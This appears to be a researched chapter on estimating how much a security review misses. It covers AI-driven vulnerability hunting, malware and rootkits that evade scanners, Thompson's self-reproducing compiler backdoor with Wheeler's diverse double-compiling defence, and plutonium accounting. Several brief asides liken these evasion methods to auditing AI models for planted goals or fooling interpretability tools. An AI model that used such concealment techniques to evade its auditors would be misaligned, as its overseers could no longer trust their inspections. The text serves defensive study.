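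Mythos Preview is an AI model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it the source code of various programs and asked it to find vulnerabilities. In OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw combined two mistakes, one usually harmless and the other usually impossible to trigger, so a reviewer who noticed either might have moved on. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Shi, Zou and colleagues had studied OpenBSD's vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and concluded that it was becoming more secure. This may well be right, since a program can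 lose most of its flaws and still keep a serious one.

The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library for processing video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line failed only if a single frame was divided into an enormous number of pieces, whereas real videos use a handful. Coverage tools would have marked the line as tested. If the five million runs were independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about six in ten million, but only for the kinds of files that the tests generated, and an attacker would build the rare file on purpose.

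Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot yet check most of these findings. By then Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds the data odd, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos is better at this than other models. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The fixed bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are better evidence about earlier reviews than the totals are, because anyone can inspect them.

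Sometimes the new searches find little. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos scan of curl, a data-transfer program that Stenberg leads and that other AI tools had already scanned. The scan reported five vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team confirmed one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug (heise online, *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*). In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) attributes this result to relentless work.

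This near-null result is fairly informative, because the same model had found serious flaws elsewhere. But the earlier AI scans may have removed the flaws that such models find most easily, and any flaws that all of them tend to miss would still be there.

### Estimating what a review missed

None of these searches came with a detection probability. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, suggested a way to estimate one. Someone plants known errors, called seeded faults, in a program and asks reviewers who do not know about them to look for faults. Suppose the reviewers find 15 of 20 seeded faults, along with 30 real ones. They found 75% of the seeded faults, so if they also found 75% of the real ones, the program had 30 / 0.75 = 40 real faults and 10 remain.

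The small sample alone makes this uncertain. Finding 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection probability of about 50% to 90%, so between 3 and 30 real faults could remain.

The more serious problem is the assumption that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. People tend to plant simple errors, such as a wrong sign or a missing line, but earlier testing has often removed the simple real ones. If the reviewers were only half as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, d for real faults would be 37.5%, the total would be 80, and 50 would remain unfound. A fault like Shellshock would be hard to plant at all, because the person planting it would first have to think of the danger that the reviewers had overlooked. Researchers who test auditors with goals planted in AI models rely on a similar assumption.

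Seeding also helps when the reviewers find no real faults. Mills's formula then estimates that zero remain, which is too optimistic, but the 75% is still an estimate of d. If the probability that the program contained a particular fault was 10% before the review, it falls to about 2.7%.

Two reviewers can estimate the number of faults without planting any, using capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so her 15 are probably about half of all the faults. That makes 30 in total, and the two have found 25 of them and missed 5. This requires the reviewers to work independently and all faults to be about equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others very subtle, both reviewers will find the obvious ones, the overlap will be large, and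 the estimate will be too low.

RAND's 5.7% also measures overlap, between the vulnerabilities a private group found and those everyone else found. Ablon notes that such a low rate may mean that vulnerabilities are plentiful or hard to find. Overlap also gives no information about a flaw like the XZ backdoor if its author has hidden it from both reviewers, because each would find nothing and the formula would divide zero by zero.

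## Malware and rootkits that hide from the scanner

Whoever planted the XZ backdoor expected people to look for it and took precautions. Most malware authors, who write software to do harm, also want to avoid detection. A detection probability that held for last year's malware may not hold for this year's, because the new authors know how last year's search worked. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no search method can remove this difficulty entirely.

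### No perfect virus detector

Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) argues by contradiction that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus.

1. Suppose that such a detector exists, and call it D. Given any program, D always finishes and always gives the right answer.
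2. Somebody can then write a program C that contains D and starts by running D on C itself.
3. If D's answer is "virus", C stops without infecting anything. C is then not a virus, so the answer was wrong.
4. If D's answer is "not a virus", C infects another program. C is then a virus, so the answer was wrong.
5. D is wrong about C in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

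C defeats only the detector it contains, and a different detector may recognise it easily. Cohen concludes that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, but no scheme can detect every virus. David Chess and Steve White of IBM later proved that for some viruses that change their own code, no detector can recognise every form without also raising false alarms. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) ranks these results among the most important in the classic theory of viruses.

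Imperfect detectors are still possible, and Cohen suggests accepting both false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. A designer can also choose which kind of error to allow. If a checker works correctly and rejects every program it cannot prove harmless, it will never pass a harmful one, but it will also reject many harmless programs. The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) applies such a checker to small programs that users want to run inside it.

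Proofs are also possible for restricted systems. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives the example of a system that can only display files, which cannot spread a virus because it cannot modify anything. Cohen considers complete isolation equally safe, but unacceptable to people who want to benefit from one another's work. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that the impossibility results require redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

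### Scanning for known malware

Antivirus programs have traditionally relied on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Antivirus Era Is Over* (2012), security firms constantly study reports of new malware and update their signature lists, and the scanner checks the code and activity of programs on a computer against the list. A signature scanner can be very accurate for malware on the list but may miss even a slightly altered version.

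Behaviour scanning looks at what a program does, such as which files it changes, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before. But Cohen points out that a virus uses the same services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself even meets his definition of a virus. The scanner therefore needs a threshold for how much unusual activity sets off an alarm, and an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. If a computer holds 200,000 files and the false alarm probability is one in 10,000 per file, a full scan will wrongly flag about 20 files.

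A scanner that recognises 99% of a collection of known malware may have a much lower d for malware outside it. The collection contains only malware that somebody has found, and the scanner's makers have probably studied much of it. Testing a frozen version of the scanner on malware found later is fairer, but this still leaves out malware nobody has found. An attacker can also buy scanners and alter his program until none of them detects it. Their d for that program is then zero on the day of release, whatever they scored on known samples. The attacker does by hand much the same thing as Cohen's program C, which consults the detector before it acts.

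### Samples that security firms already had

Stuxnet, Flame and fast16 all ran for a long time before anyone noticed, and security firms had received copies of all three without recognising them. Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Flame spied on computers in the Middle East by recording sound, screenshots and network traffic. The older fast16 tampered with the results of engineering calculations.

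| Malware | Earliest known trace | Sample reached an archive | Researchers recognised it | Time in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2005 | November 2007 | Late 2012 | About 5 years |
| Flame | Early 2010 or before | 2010 | May 2012 | About 2 years |
| fast16 | July 2005 | October 2016 | By April 2026 | Over 9 years |

The best-known versions of Stuxnet date from June 2009 onwards and were discovered in mid-2010, after a Belarusian antivirus firm examined malfunctioning computers in Iran. The researchers noticed gaps in the version numbers, which suggested there were versions they had not seen. UPI (2013) reports that Symantec, an American security firm, found version 0.5 during a routine search of its own malware database. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that somebody had submitted this version to a scanning service in November 2007,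 and that the attackers had registered its control servers two years earlier. They had programmed it to stop spreading in July 2009, about a year before Stuxnet was discovered. The paper adds that other versions are known to exist but that nobody has recovered them.

Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found the Flame malware by accident while looking for a different program that was deleting data. Kaspersky's *The Flame* dates the malware's first use to early 2010 at the latest. VSDaily's *Research found Flame linked to more malwares* reports that a later study of Flame's control servers moved that date back to December 2006.

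Mikko Hyppönen, the chief research officer of the Finnish antivirus firm F-Secure, then searched his company's archive and found samples of Flame from 2010 and 2011. Automated systems had collected them but never marked them for closer examination. In *On Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame*, Hyppönen (2012) called this "a failure for our company, and for the antivirus industry in general". He wrote that they failed because ordinary antivirus products cannot protect well against malware from well-funded states. The attackers had apparently tested their programs against all the relevant products before releasing them, and Flame's code looked more like a business database than malware. He thought similar attacks were highly likely to be under way undetected.

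Schneier (2012), in *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware*, rejected this explanation. He replied that criminals also test their malware against antivirus products, and he suspected that the firms had ignored Flame because it spread so slowly that it never seemed to be a problem. The archives partly support him, because the firms missed programs that they already had and could have taken apart. But they receive enormous numbers of files and can examine few by hand, so a program that the automated filter does not flag is unlikely to get a closer look. Better filtering might have raised d considerably, and by 2012 Hyppönen himself thought that the industry should have done better.

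The same pattern appeared after Flame with fast16. Its main file has a creation date of August 2005 and had been on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, since October 2016 (The Hacker News, 2026). The name "fast16" also appeared in a list of attack tools that hackers published in 2017. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne connected the two and described the program in *fast16* (2026). Old samples are therefore useful even if nobody understood them when they were collected, because later researchers can search them again with better methods.

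### Comparing two views of the same computer

Hyppönen's searches failed, but they could have succeeded because the files were not hidden. A rootkit is malicious software that hides itself by altering the system it runs on. An antivirus scanner normally gets its list of files from the operating system. A rootkit can alter the part of the operating system that produces this list so that it omits the malicious files, and the scanner then never compares them with its signatures.

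Microsoft researchers ran an antivirus scanner on a computer infected with Hacker Defender, then the most popular Windows rootkit. The scanner had the rootkit's signature but found nothing. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that detects rootkits by checking whether anything is being hidden.

GhostBuster uses cross-view detection, which compares a system's own report with one obtained by an independent route. It first requests a list of files through the usual Windows functions. It then bypasses those functions and reads the disk's master file table, the index in which Windows records every file. If a file appears in the index but not in the list, something is hiding it. The tool makes the same kind of comparison for running programs and for the settings that start programs automatically.

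| What the malware hid | Independent source | Malicious or hiding programs detected | Time for the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Master file table | 10 of 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines, 38 minutes on one |
| Automatic start settings | Raw settings files | 6 of 6 | 18 to 63 seconds |
| Running programs and their components | Lists in the kernel | 5 of 5 | 1 to 5 seconds |

Several programs hid more than one kind of thing, so the table covers 12 different programs. GhostBuster detected all of them without using signatures. If the 12 were a random sample of rootkits, this result would put d above about 78% with 95% confidence. But they were a convenience sample, mostly from websites, and the designers had studied how they worked. The standard scan missed one of them, the FU rootkit, because FU had altered the list that the tool used for comparison. GhostBuster found it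 only in an advanced mode that read a different list.

False alarms were rare because legitimate programs seldom hide, and the file scans inside the running system produced none. A more common approach compares a system with an earlier snapshot of itself. This can also catch malware that does not hide, but it sets off many false alarms because ordinary updates change the system too.

GhostBuster detects only software that hides. As *Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Vo and colleagues, 2004) puts it, "The best way to hide is not trying to hide." A signature scanner can miss software that does hide, so the Microsoft team ran GhostBuster from inside the antivirus program. If the Hacker Defender rootkit hid, GhostBuster's comparison exposed it, and if it did not, the scanner recognised its signature. The second search therefore adds a lot to d. Auditors of AI models could likewise compare independent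 views of a model.

### Examination from outside and measurement by hardware

A comparison inside the running system is reliable only if the rootkit has not interfered with both views. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rootkit with enough control can tamper with the low-level scan, so they also started the computer from a clean CD and read its disk while the suspect operating system was not running. Files changed between the two scans, which caused false alarms, usually two or fewer per machine. When the infected system was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running as a program on a real one, they could switch it off and read its disk from the real computer. That test caused no false alarms because both scans read the disk in exactly the same state.

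Examining a machine from outside gives better evidence but is less convenient, so people do it rarely, often only when they already suspect something. It also works less well for memory, whose contents normally disappear when the machine switches off. Wang and colleagues recommend a separate hardware card that reads the memory directly, without involving the operating system. Outside scans also cover only certain places. GhostBuster, for example, did not cover code in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine.

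Hardware-rooted measurement moves the check to before the operating system starts. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores a record of what the machine ran at startup. Before each piece of startup software hands over to the next, it computes the next one's hash, a short number that changes if the software changes at all. The chip then updates its record as follows:

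new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece)

Software can add to this record but cannot undo an entry without restarting the machine. The chip signs the record, and another computer compares it with the value that an unaltered system would produce. If a rootkit replaces part of the startup software, the record changes before the rootkit runs, so the rootkit cannot restore the expected value.

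This depends on the chip and on the first piece of code, which nothing earlier measures. It shows only that the startup software was what was expected, and that software may have flaws that let an attacker in later. Wang and colleagues point out that most Windows rootkits at the time did not modify the operating system's files and attached themselves in the same way as many legitimate programs. The operating system's own code would therefore still have matched its known-good hash.

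### Could a hypervisor rootkit be undetectable?

Joanna Rutkowska, a Polish security researcher, doubted early on that cross-view detection would catch every rootkit. In *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (Rutkowska, 2005), she noted that many people had started to regard it as the ultimate way to do so. In 2006 she presented Blue Pill, a prototype rootkit that moved a running copy of Windows onto its own thin hypervisor, which is software that runs beneath an operating system and controls its access to the hardware. Rutkowska claimed that this could make malware 100% undetectable, even to people who knew how it worked, because every scanner inside Windows would then be running in an environment the attacker controlled.

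Researchers Thomas Ptacek, Nate Lawson and Peter Ferrie disputed this in 2007 and challenged her to a test. She would install Blue Pill on one of two laptops, and they would identify which one. They argued that a hypervisor has to intervene in some operations, which takes time and uses parts of the processor's memory. They also argued that a detector needs to find only one discrepancy, whereas the rootkit has to conceal them all. Tal Garfinkel, Keith Adams and two colleagues similarly argued in *Compatibility Is Not Transparency* (2007) that building a hypervisor indistinguishable from real hardware is fundamentally infeasible.

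Rutkowska replied that two laptops were too few, since a guess would be right half the time. With five laptops, each either infected or clean, a guess would be right only about 3% of the time. She also wanted about $400,000 to fund two people to work on the prototype for six months. The critics took this as an admission that no undetectable rootkit yet existed. The contest never took place, so nobody measured a detection probability for either side's methods.

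Her stronger argument was that detecting a hypervisor is different from detecting a malicious one. Companies were starting to run many of their systems on legitimate hypervisors, and an alarm that goes off on all of them is useless. That is true of those systems, but on a laptop that should have no hypervisor, finding one is strong evidence of an attack. The critics seem to have been right that a hypervisor can't realistically hide completely from software inside the machine. But a typical scanner would not necessarily have caught Blue Pill, because somebody first had to build the right test and run it.

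### What "no evidence of compromise" means

When investigators report "no evidence of compromise" after a suspected break-in, they mean they found no trace of an intruder in the records and machines they examined. Such a report is of little use without a list of those machines, the period the records cover and the methods used. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, finds that some intruders stay unnoticed for longer by hiding in edge devices, which connect a network to the internet and often lack standard monitoring. If a device keeps no records, a search of its records has a detection probability of zero.

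Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, rose to 14 days from 11 the year before. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives the 2015 median as 146 days and reports that organisations discovered 52% of breaches themselves and learned of 34% from outsiders. Endigest, a news digest, gives a dwell time of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false identities. If that figure is a median and an organisation keeps its records for 90 days, more than half of such intruders would have entered before the records begin.

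These figures cover only discovered intrusions, so they probably understate how long intruders stay. The median also falls when criminals reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, even if detection has not improved.

When responders cannot establish that a system is clean, they often rebuild it by wiping it, reinstalling the software from a trusted copy and changing the passwords. Jesper Johansson, then at Microsoft, wrote in 2004 that this is the only way to clean a compromised system. Cohen had explained why 20 years earlier. Precise removal depends on precise detection, because a responder who cannot tell which objects are infected doesn't know what to remove. Rebuilding removes everything, so responders don't need to identify the infected objects. But it takes time and can destroy evidence about how the intruder got in, and an intruder who also controls another machine on the network may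 come back.

The trusted copy is the weak point. Cohen warned that if a virus waits a long time before doing damage, even the backups may have to be discarded. The median time from break-in to discovery in Mandiant's cases was 14 days, so a backup made two weeks before discovery would already postdate the break-in in about half of them. Attackers increasingly target the backup systems themselves, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Reinstalling from the supplier's packages does not help if the malicious code came with them, as the XZ backdoor did.

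## Compilers that conceal tampering, and how to check them

A user who does not want to trust a supplier's packages can download the source code, read all of it and build the program herself, but this does not protect her if somebody has tampered with her compiler.

A compiler turns source code into an executable, a file of processor instructions that people can read only with great effort. The compiler is itself an executable with its own source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an older compiler to build it. Many then use the new compiler to compile its own source again, because new versions tend to produce faster code and this makes the compiler itself faster. A compiler in use today may therefore have been built through a long series of earlier compilers, and its source code contains no trace of anything they added to the executable.

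### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a US Air Force study of the Multics operating system, considers how an attacker could hide a trap door, now usually called a backdoor. A trap door added only to an executable leaves no sign in the source code, but it disappears when someone recompiles the program. Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the compiler can put the others back, even if the owners recompile the whole system. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so its trap door could also survive its own recompilation. According to the Multics history website Multicians, the report gave this idea only a few lines.

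Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made famous what is now called the trusting-trust attack in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He gave the lecture in 1983 and published it in August 1984, according to *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004).

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the program that handles logins and adds a backdoor to it.
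2. He adds code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source and installs the new executable.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't remove the tampering, because the tampered executable does the compiling and adds it again. The tests that aviation standards use to qualify tools might not expose it either, because the compiler compiles every other program correctly.

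Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), Schneier reports that the victims did not notice it even when they disassembled the executables. A disassembler turns an executable into a readable list of instructions, and Thompson's compiler had tampered with the disassembler too. The attack had compromised the inspection itself, as with the antivirus scanner that got its list of files from an infected operating system. An auditor who relied on a single interpretability tool could be vulnerable in the same way.

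A bug made Thompson's compiler grow by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. The victims noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson is not sure that they ever realised what was going on. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who later developed a defence against the attack, gives this account on his website, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, correcting his earlier statement that nobody ever detected the attack.

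Some readers of Schneier's post thought the danger was exaggerated, because the tampering has to recognise a compiler whose source keeps changing. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) accepts that such attacks can be fragile, but replies that an attacker can include several ways of recognising each target, so that others may still work if one fails.

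Attackers have tampered with programming tools. The Induc virus, discovered in 2009, altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled carried the virus. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and the security firm FireEye estimated that this had put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps. Developers normally get Delphi and Xcode ready-built, so these attackers had little need for tampering that would survive recompiling the compiler.

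### Why simpler checks fail

Many compiler developers run a bootstrap test, in which they compile the compiler's source code several times, each time with the compiler they just built, and check that the last two results are identical. A tampered compiler can pass this test because it adds the same tampering every time.

A tester could also compile the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler and compare the result directly with the suspect. The two will almost certainly differ even if both are clean, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. The tester would then have to show that the two executables always behave alike, and Wheeler notes that no method can decide this in general. The proof that no such method exists resembles Cohen's argument about virus detectors.

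Users could also abandon the suspect compiler for the second one, but they would then have to trust that one completely instead.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, briefly suggested a better method in a 1998 posting. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, analysed it in a 2005 paper and proved it correct in his 2009 dissertation.

Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler and S its published source code. Suppose its makers say they built A by compiling S with a compiler they had also built from S. Let T be an independent compiler that can compile S.

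1. Compile S with T, and call the result X. X is a version of the suspect compiler, but its instructions differ from A's because T chose them.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A is clean, A and X are two translations of the same program, so they should give the same output for the same input. The makers got A by running a compiler built from S on S, and the tester got Y the same way, so A and Y should be identical.

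If A carries self-copying tampering, it contains code that is not in S. T did not put that code into X, so X does not put it into Y, and the comparison shows a difference.

Several people who commented on Schneier's post objected that two compilers never produce identical code. X and A do differ for that reason, but the method compares Y with A, which come from two versions of the same compiler. T can even generate code for a different type of processor, and it can be very slow because it has to compile only one program.

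If the makers built A with an older version of the compiler whose source was different, the tester compiles the older source in step 1 and S in step 2. She then has to review both sources for malicious code.

### Assumptions, false alarms and misses

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The tester has the exact source and build settings that the makers used | A clean compiler fails to match |
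| The suspect compiler is repeatable, so the same input always gives the same output | A clean compiler fails to match |
| T translates the source correctly | A clean compiler usually fails to match |
| T and the machine it runs on do not add the same tampering as the suspect | A tampered compiler matches |
| The file that the tester compares is the one that actually runs, and the comparison tool is honest | A tampered compiler matches |

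A compiler can produce different output from the same source code for ordinary reasons. Some compilers write the time of compilation into their output, choose between equally good instructions at random, or order their output by memory addresses that change from run to run. Developers can usually fix this, for instance by letting the user set the starting value of the random number generator.

A match is this method's null result, and the method's detection probability d depends mainly on whether T is independent. T may contain malicious code as long as that code does not affect this compilation in the same way as any malicious code in A. The tester can choose T after the attacker has acted, and can even write a secret one, so the attacker would have to tamper in advance with every compiler she might pick. Older compilers are especially useful because they are unlikely to contain an attack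 on a program that did not yet exist.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has tampered with A and, if so, a 5% chance that they also put the same tampering into T. Then d is 95%, and a match lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. A second match, using another compiler with an independent 5% chance of the same tampering, lowers it to about 0.03%. The chances may well be related, though, since an attacker who can reach one compiler may be able to reach others, or the two compilers may share an ancestor.

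One objection to diverse double-compiling is that supposedly independent programs often fail together, as Butler and Finelli feared for aircraft software written by different teams to the same specification. Wheeler answers that the method is meant to detect deliberate, self-copying code, which two teams are extremely unlikely to write by accident in the same form. The compilers also need to agree only on the source code in question, whereas aircraft programs must agree on every input they could receive in flight. He concedes that the method would miss an ordinary bug that affected both compilers identically.

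A rootkit could break the last assumption in the table by showing the tester a clean copy of A while the machine runs a tampered one. Wheeler's remedy is to shut down the suspect system and read the file directly from storage, as the Microsoft researchers did when they scanned a disk from a clean CD.

### What Wheeler proved

An automated theorem prover found Wheeler's formal proofs, and a separate program checked every step. There are three.

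- If Y matches A, and T compiles the source correctly, then A corresponds exactly to S, meaning that A does everything S specifies and nothing else. The proof also assumes that a correct build of S can compile S correctly.
- Under normal conditions, which include a clean suspect and a repeatable compiler, Y always matches A. If they differ, at least one assumption must be false, though the mismatch does not reveal which.
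- If the makers' earlier compiler translated the source correctly, one of the assumptions behind the second result follows, so testers may find the conditions easier to check.

The first result does not depend on repeatable output, so a match is good evidence even if the compiler behaves randomly. A mismatch may be a false alarm caused by that randomness or by a harmless change, such as someone adding unused data to the end of the file.

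The proofs cannot establish that a particular T is clean. Wheeler therefore says that when nobody has proved T correct, a match is like a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

### Demonstrations on four compilers

Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, two versions of a small compiler for the Lisp programming language, and GCC, a C compiler that much of the world's software depends on.

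| Suspect compiler | Independent compiler | First result | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc | GCC | Mismatch | A known bug and two bytes that tcc never set |
| Lisp, clean version | GNU Clisp | Match | None |
| Lisp, tampered version | GNU Clisp | Mismatch | Deliberate tampering |
| GCC | Intel's C compiler | Mismatch | A library that the build process did not rebuild |

The bug in tcc affected how it stored some constants. When tcc compiled itself, it used a longer form of certain instructions than a tcc built by GCC did, although both forms had the same effect. It also reserved 12 bytes for a type of number that needs only 10 and did not set the other two, which held arbitrary values. After Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both problems, the results matched.

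The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written the two Lisp compilers for his research on this kind of attack. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly and could reproduce themselves from the clean source, but diverse double-compiling distinguished them. When Wheeler examined the differences between the tampered compiler and Y, he quickly found code that checked for a login program, which an untampered compiler doesn't need.

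GCC was much harder. Wheeler first hoped to check a copy that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built, so he built his own. He chose version 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer versions. The executable contained the name of the folder in which he built it, so he had to reuse that name. The results still differed. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage, although its instructions described a full rebuild, so the executable mixed the output of two compilers. Once he fixed this, the results were identical.

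The GCC test shows that the method works on a large, real compiler. It provides no evidence about the copies of GCC that people were using, because Wheeler checked a copy he had made for the test. The demonstrations provide little evidence about d, since only one small compiler of the four had been tampered with. The proof and the independence of T together give a stronger reason to expect a high d. The demonstrations provide more evidence about false alarms, because two of the three compilers that failed to match at first were clean. A tester who gets a mismatch may need weeks of investigation to find out whether it is a sign of tampering.

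### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. Diverse double-compiling requires reproducible builds, but they are also useful without a second compiler. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, malware on the company's build system inserted a backdoor during compilation. Reviewers of the stored source could not have seen it, but somebody who rebuilt the program on a clean machine would have got a different executable. But if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, all the rebuilt copies will match and contain its backdoor.

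Time stamps and lists that come out in a different order each time are common obstacles to reproducible builds. Wheeler's page, which he was still updating in 2026, describes many projects working on such problems. Debian's developers aim to make every package reproducible and have made a lot of progress. Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, has a reproducible installation image, and Yocto, a project for building Linux systems for embedded devices, automatically checks that its builds are reproducible.

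Adoption of reproducible builds is uneven. Simon Butler and colleagues interviewed software practitioners and managers for a 2022 study and found that companies valued these builds in safety-critical and security work, but saw no tangible commercial benefit in advertising them. Some suppliers also make builds difficult to compare. Apple, for example, encrypts even free apps in its store, so outsiders cannot examine the executable without breaking the phone's protections. Where exact reproduction is impractical, testers can accept a "semantically equivalent" build, which differs only in ways that should not affect how the program runs, such as dates. This is weaker evidence, because somebody has to decide which differences are harmless.

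Bootstrappable builds address the chain of earlier compilers used to build a compiler. Their developers start from an executable small enough for a person to inspect and use it to build a simple compiler, then a better one, until they can compile a whole operating system. GNU Mes, a small C compiler, is used in this way for the operating system GNU Guix and has helped halve the ready-made executable code that Guix starts from. Wheeler also lists *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026) by Laurent Huberdeau, which starts from the standard Unix command interpreter. Testers can start from any of several independent versions of that interpreter.

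Wheeler believes that GNU Mes was also the subject of the first publicly acknowledged use of diverse double-compiling outside his own work. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical results every time. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the systems shared many components and three of the tests used versions of the same compiler.

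None of these methods checks whether the source code is benign. The XZ backdoor would have passed a reproducible-build check that started from the released package, because every rebuild would have included it. In 2016 developers discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally catch this, because a compiler whose source openly adds such calls still matches its source. Harmful source can also look innocent. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel by writing "=" where a reader would expect "==".

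If the assumptions hold, a match therefore shows that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. It does not show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it, and they may miss a flaw.

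## Plutonium accounts and losses too small to measure

Wheeler could compare two compilers bit for bit, so a single differing byte was enough to show a mismatch. Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of plutonium that should be in a plant with the amount that is there, but they know both amounts only from measurements that are slightly wrong. They therefore cannot always tell a small theft from a measurement error.

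The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Their hardest job is at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, and at plants that mix plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. These plants handle plutonium as liquid and powder, which inspectors cannot count the way they count fuel rods.

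### How the accounts work

The plant's operator starts with the plutonium in stock at the beginning of a period, adds what the plant received and subtracts what it shipped to get the book figure. Staff then measure the plutonium on hand, and the difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF.

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 600 kg and ships 620 kg, the book figure is 80 kg. If staff find 77 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. If they find 82 kg, the MUF is −2 kg, even though no extra plutonium has arrived.

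MUF is rarely zero even if nobody steals anything. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. Powder collects in the cracks and corners of equipment, and staff can recover all of it only by taking the equipment apart. Some plutonium leaves with the waste, in sludge or the cut-up metal tubes that held the fuel, where instruments measure it poorly. One form of plutonium also decays into another element, americium. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that at WAK, a small reprocessing plant in Germany, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the analysis left out any plutonium in undissolved particles. The receipts may also be wrong, because reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains instead of measuring it.

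A MUF of zero does not prove that nothing is missing, since an error of 3 kg in one direction would hide a theft of 3 kg. The operator could also falsify the figures. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of items themselves and extrapolate the average difference from the operator's figures to the whole stock. If 200 cans contain on average 50 grams less than the operator declared, 10 kg is missing.

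### What the IAEA wants to detect

These inspections are meant to detect in time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. An advisory group of technical experts quantified these goals in 1977. Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the group offered its numbers as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

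| Material | Significant quantity | IAEA estimate of the time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
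| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

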